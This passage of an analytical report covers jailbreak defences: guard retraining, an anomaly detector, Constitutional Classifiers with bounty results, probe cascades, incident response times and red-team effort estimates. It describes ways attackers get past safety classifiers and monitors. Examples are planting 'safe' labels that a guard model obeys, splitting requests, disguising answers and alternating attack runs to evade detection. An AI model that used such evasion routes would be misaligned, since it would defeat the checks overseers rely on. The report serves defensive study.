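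All five defences made the system refuse more harmless prompts, and fine-tuning had the smallest effect. The researchers had set the fine-tuned guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. However, the harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat, so the guard may partly have learned to recognise WildChat prompts. The collection had also been filtered for inappropriate content, which would remove many of the harmless prompts a guard is most likely to flag. Sangfor's method deals with this risk more directly because half of its generated examples are harmless prompts that share the attack's style or topic.

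The many-shot attack never got past Llama Guard 2 in its ordinary form, but it succeeded after the researchers added a note to each message stating that the message was safe and that its safety assessment should be "safe". A guard that is a language model may follow instructions in the text it is supposed to classify.

### What retraining on one threat did for the next

Sangfor trained each new version of its guard on all the earlier threats plus one more, so a version's scores on later threats show how well it detects attacks it was not trained on. The table gives F1 scores on attacks written in mathematical symbols, the last of the six threats. LogicBreak is a published attack of this kind that Sangfor did not use in training.

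| Latest threat added to training | Mathematical symbols, mostly customers' prompts | LogicBreak |
|---|---|---|
| None (March version) | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Classical Chinese | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| False territorial claims | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Help with gambling | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Role-play framing | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Mathematical symbols | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Five rounds of retraining on other threats raised F1 on the customers' prompts by 0.11, compared with 0.28 for a single later round on the attack itself. Only two of the five earlier rounds added an attack method, so this is a weak test of whether training on many methods would help. But the results suggest that retraining on each new attack mainly protects against that attack and its variants.

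The guard retained its earlier gains. Its final version still had an F1 of 0.96 on classical Chinese, because each round retrained the base model with the examples kept from all previous rounds.

### Noticing an unknown source of attacks

All these measurements begin after someone has identified the attack. The detector of Qian and colleagues addresses the earlier step of identifying it. It raises an alarm when the lowest of its averages of −log *p* is above a threshold three times in a row.

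Suppose the known sources are a role-play attack and a suffix attack, and the stream has so far contained only role-play prompts. A typical prompt has a *p* of 0.4 for role-play and 0.01 for suffixes, which gives averages of 0.92 and 4.61. The role-play average is far below 2.56, the threshold in the main test. An alarm that needed only one average above the threshold would go off here, although no new attack has appeared.

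The attacker now switches to an unfamiliar encoding. Its prompts have a *p* of 0.03 for role-play and 0.01 for suffixes, so each prompt contributes 3.51 and 4.61 to the averages, respectively.

| New prompts among the last ten | Average for role-play | Average for suffixes | Lower average above 2.56? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 4.61 | No |
| 6 | 2.47 | 4.61 | No |
| 7 | 2.73 | 4.61 | Yes |
| 8 | 2.99 | 4.61 | Yes |
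| 9 | 3.25 | 4.61 | Yes, alarm |

The alarm goes off at the ninth new prompt. In a test with short streams, the real detector also needed about nine prompts on average when it succeeded.

Its detection rate of 45.8% comes from a longer test that used 500 prompts from a known source and then 500 from an unseen one. When it failed, it usually raised no alarm during any of the 500 attacks. The version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream did better because many small signs can add up to an alarm even if no group of ten prompts would trigger one. Neither version raised a false alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known source.

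The detector mostly missed attacks whose activations resembled those of a known method. Attackers could also evade it by alternating runs of known and unseen attacks. It flagged 8% of the unseen runs when each run was three prompts long, and 45% when each was 12. With the shorter runs, it still flagged at least one unseen run in 61% of the streams.

Adding the alarms to an existing defence raises the share of originally successful attacks stopped by 7 to 10 points, from 39.7% for MTK alone or 30.4% for Prompt Guard 2 alone. This assumes that the stricter review after an alarm stops every attack it receives. Only five to eight of every 100 additional prompts sent for review were attacks that would have succeeded. The rest were failed attacks, because the streams contained only attacks. In real traffic, most of the additional prompts would come from ordinary users.

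### Other ways to find new attacks

*AdaptiveGuard* checks prompts one at a time to find unfamiliar ones. In its paper's tests, it recognized 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks and needed a median of two update steps to reach its best detection rate. Its training had included jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar input, which may help explain why it was much worse at flagging Sangfor's threats. Even when Ming and colleagues trained it on all of Sangfor's generated examples for the four threats it had flagged, its final F1 was lower than that of Sangfor's guard.

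Sangfor searches for groups of unusual prompts. It measures the average distance between each conversation and its ten nearest training examples, then clusters the conversations above the 99th percentile. Staff review a cluster once it has 30 members. This suits a new topic that many customers ask about, but an attacker who sends fewer than 30 similar prompts might never trigger a review.

Sangfor relies on people to learn of new jailbreak techniques from customers' reports, internal testing, recent papers and security forums. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) automates some of this reading by periodically searching for new jailbreak research and summarizing each paper as an entry its detection agent can consult. That could shorten the delay after a method is published, but it cannot help against a method its inventors keep secret. Active monitoring, which tests what a suspected exploit unlocks, does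 not depend on publication.

### Response times from developers

AI companies have published plans for responding to jailbreaks, but few figures on how long this takes. In 2025 Anthropic described its approach as making its systems harder to jailbreak, detecting jailbreaks when they occur and repeatedly improving its defences. No company appears to have published how long new jailbreaks typically worked before anyone noticed them.

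The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a technique that made the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier on 30 June, 18 days later. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

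The 18 days are a poor measure of retraining time because they include a joint review of the evidence with the government and Amazon. Public exposure lasted about three days because Anthropic took the model offline, which immediately stopped the attack but also all legitimate use. The stakes may have been low in this case because, according to Anthropic, every other model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report.

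CNAS, a US think tank, reports in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. It recommends a permanent government process for receiving reports, reproducing each attack and its variants, and testing them on other companies' models. Testing variants would be especially useful here because the 99% figure covers only the reported technique.

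Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which can rate a jailbreak higher if no fix is available soon. For the most severe kind, the company promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. These steps should speed up the response to reported jailbreaks but do little about unreported ones.

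Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when misuse requires many exchanges over a long period, and worst when a single answer can cause serious harm. An update after 16 hours could interrupt a project that needs weeks of help, but it would come too late if the attacker needed only one set of instructions and already had it.

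## Deployed classifiers against paid human attackers, 2025 to 2026

Slow retraining matters less if new jailbreaks are hard to find. AI companies measure how hard they are to find by paying red-teamers to attack their systems. Red-teamers are adaptive attackers, and Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that adaptive attacks defeated many published defences. The most detailed public record of paid attacks on safety classifiers comes from Anthropic, which has tested two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers.

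### Training data from a written list of rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted list includes school chemistry, common medicines and household products, so that the classifiers learn not to flag every mention of a chemical.

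A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for the categories on both lists. Software then disguises these examples by translating them, rewording them or applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Another model generates further attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks. To cover a new kind of harm, developers edit the list and generate new examples. New jailbreak techniques are harder to cover, because a person or a model has to produce them first.

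The first generation had separate classifiers for the prompt and the response. The response classifier gives a score after every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through. Since the system can't take back text the user has already seen, the classifier's prediction after *t* tokens is the highest score so far,

P(harmful | first *t* tokens) = max over *i* ≤ *t* of σ(*z_i*),

where *z_i* is the raw score after token *i*. If successive scores are 5%, 60% and 20%, the prediction after the third token is still 60%. Training on this maximum alone can be unstable, so training starts with the ordinary scores and shifts gradually to the maximum. In a test on 10,000 responses to jailbreaks, the system blocked 117 responses too late, after some harmful text had already appeared.

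### Automated tests with new disguises

Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5,681 attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The attempts used jailbreak techniques that were not among the disguises in the training data. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

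This is a strong result for unfamiliar techniques, but 4.4% is an average, and some of the held-out disguises may have been variants of ones in the training data. The researchers also used their jailbreak dataset to set the classifiers' thresholds, which may have improved the score.

The response classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The disguises were new to the prompt classifier, but the answers may still have resembled those the response classifier had trained on. The held-out attacks were also more likely to garble the model's answers, which made those answers look suspicious.

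In one experiment, the researchers trained classifiers with a quarter of the usual amount of data and varied the number of techniques used to disguise it. Classifiers trained with more techniques were generally more robust. This experiment comes closer than DARWIN to the missing test of whether diverse attack methods make a separate classifier more robust, but like DARWIN, it measures diversity by the number of techniques rather than attack families.

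### A bounty for ten answers

For the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to find a single jailbreak that would extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the system worked, offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak and paid out $95,000 in total. It estimates that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the test (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

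The attackers submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, though nine answered at least seven questions at that standard. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five.

Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the definition. The nine reports would count if a universal jailbreak only had to get answers to most of the questions, in half the detail. Sharma and colleagues require highly detailed answers to the vast majority, and they argue that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest. The most successful participants reworded questions to sound harmless, or got very long answers that scored well because of their length. Anthropic later reported that participants found one universal jailbreak in a bounty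 on the first generation, presumably in a later programme.

This early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the bounty tested a system that Anthropic could not have deployed. An improved version cut refusals to about 1.74% and did better on a sample of the participants' prompts, but nobody had designed those prompts to beat it.

On the same sample, the model gave harmful answers to about 14% of the prompts when its only defence was its own refusal training. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the response classifier cut it further to 0.5%. Even a model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to only 16%, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get them past the classifiers.

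### How much partial answers help

Incomplete answers may be of little use in a long project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which every step must succeed. They assume a 95% chance of success at a step with a fully detailed answer and 50% with a half-detailed one. Based on the best participant's results, they assume that an attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The average chance of success per step is then

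0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, the attacker's chance of success is 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%, compared with 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, without the classifiers.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that attackers can't recover from mistakes. If they noticed every failure and could retry each step once with the same odds, their chance of success would be 6.6% with the classifiers and 88% without them. The classifiers would then reduce the chance of success by a factor of 13, rather than about 36,000. Sharma and colleagues present the model only as an illustration and acknowledge that real attackers could ask follow-up questions.

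### Reading the prompt and response together

The two classes of attack that evaded the first generation of classifiers, splitting up the request and disguising the answer, also made the protected model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two attacks worries them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that damage the answers less.

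Anthropic's main remedy was the exchange classifier, which was the prompt classifier applied to the response as well as the prompt. It needed no special training for this.

In tests, the exchange classifier more than halved the rate at which human attackers found serious vulnerabilities. Some of the gain may have come from using a larger model, because the old response classifier was smaller. The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the two classifiers it replaced.

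### A cheap probe and a larger classifier

To reduce the cost, Anthropic arranged the classifiers in a cascade. A cheap classifier screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. If *c₁* and *c₂* are the costs of the two classifiers per exchange and *f* is the share sent on, the average cost is

*c₁* + *f* × *c₂*.

In an intermediate version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed 10% of traffic on to it. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second classifier on everything. The final version screens traffic with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5%. Its average compute is about 0.055 on the same scale, roughly an eighth of the intermediate version's.

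The cheap classifier can have a fairly high false positive rate because it doesn't block anything by itself. But if an attack keeps the probe's score low, the larger classifier never sees it. For exchanges that do reach the larger classifier, the system combines the two raw scores:

*z* = 0.55 *z*_probe + 0.45 *z*_classifier.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, which the system compares with its threshold.

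Training the probe poses a problem because each label covers a whole exchange, and the beginning of a harmful answer may be harmless. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and weight each position *t* by

*w_t* = exp(*z̄_t*) / Σᵢ exp(*z̄_i*),

where *z̄_t* is the averaged score. With scores of −3, −2 and 2, the last position gets about 98% of the weight. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless without a large penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange also gets a large weight, so training penalizes it heavily.

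The researchers tested the probe, which read all the model's layers, on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used in training. At a refusal rate of 0.1%, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it. The probe did better than the low-compute classifier in the intermediate version and almost as well as the high-compute one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with the high-compute classifier worked best, partly because their errors overlapped less than those of two text classifiers.

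This is good evidence that reading activations adds something to reading text, since the probe and the text classifiers were trained on the same kind of data. It is weaker evidence about new attack families, because the test held out attackers rather than methods, and different people attacking the same kind of system may well use similar methods. Fomin's probe did much worse on datasets left out of its training, though it used far less specialized data. Anthropic's probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

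### How certain the improvement is

Anthropic compared four systems by how often red-teamers found a high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. The table also shows how much compute each system used relative to the first generation and what share of real traffic it refused.

| System | Queries | Vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
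|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system's rate is about a quarter of the first one's, but it is based on a single vulnerability. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce an average of 198 × 13 / 695, or about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding one or none is

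e⁻³·⁷ × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12.

A system no better than the first would therefore do this well about 12% of the time, or about 15% after allowing for uncertainty in the first system's rate.

The evidence is stronger when the three later systems are combined. Red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 18.6 expected at the first system's rate. Even allowing for uncertainty in that rate, there would be a less than 5% chance of finding so few if the later systems were as easy to break as the first. The later systems were probably harder to break, but these figures can't reliably rank them against one another.

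The conditions also changed between tests. The first system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the last protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions and marking schemes to practise with. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. Better practice material should have helped attackers, while the lower rewards may have discouraged them from reporting less complete jailbreaks.

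Participants found four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions on the first system, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found one on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none on either cascade, despite spending about 1,736 hours on the final cascade. But outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of text classifiers, so an unsuccessful bounty is weak evidence that none exist.

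### Protection against hacking requests in 2026

Anthropic used the same design, with a probe and a larger classifier, to block hacking requests to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a public bounty for attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, which was running very similar safeguards. In about 100,000 attempts and roughly 1,000 hours of effort, participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful.

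The rules made these attacks harder than they would be in real use. Participants could not run highly automated attacks, because they had no direct programming access to the model, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after the system blocked them.

Anthropic's own automated attacker could backtrack and split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. Anthropic considers the 5% a minor weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

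Outside experts made more progress than the bounty participants. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found a jailbreak that worked on individual hacking questions. After about two more days, its staff could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not get it to complete a long attack reliably. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. The company had developed its method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it.

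Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. The technique from Amazon's researchers appeared within three days of the release, but it bypassed the safeguards on particular vulnerability-finding tasks, so it does not show that a universal jailbreak existed.

OpenAI has also adopted classifiers that read activations. Its *Path to Astra* describes adding them with GPT-5.6 to detect hacking requests. If the activations suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the response while a separate check decides whether to block it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ. Text classifiers can be moved to the next model more easily.

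Four private companies tested the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The companies had more information than ordinary users, including which part of the system had blocked each attempt. However, OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits. These searches had access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safety policies, which made finding jailbreaks easier. OpenAI then added protections against the jailbreaks it had found.

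Astra itself also became harder to jailbreak. Without its classifiers, it refused 91.5% of a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that supplied no training data, so the result is some evidence that adversarial training generalizes. But OpenAI generated the prompts to beat earlier models, which makes the difference look larger than it would with attacks designed for Astra.

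### Hours needed to find a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute provides the best independent estimates of the effort experts need to jailbreak a model. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an increase from minutes to several hours between model generations. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart, so an attack that took ten minutes on one would take nearly seven hours on the other. The 40-fold figure compares only two models, though, and the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

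The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the kind of harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies had concentrated their defences on a few dangerous subjects, so a long time in one domain is little evidence of a long time in another.

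The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team also bypassed safeguards against hacking, getting hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. This was probably the test described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, in which experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking query that OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks.

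Comparing these six hours with the days spent on Fable 5 would be misleading. The institute says its Fable 5 results were interim, and much of the time went into adapting its methods to longer tasks. The times also come from experts who already knew many techniques. A beginner might need far longer to find a jailbreak, but almost no time to use one that an expert had shared.

Automation could reduce the human effort further. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying it on safeguards similar to Fable 5's. The method got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but did not produce a universal jailbreak.
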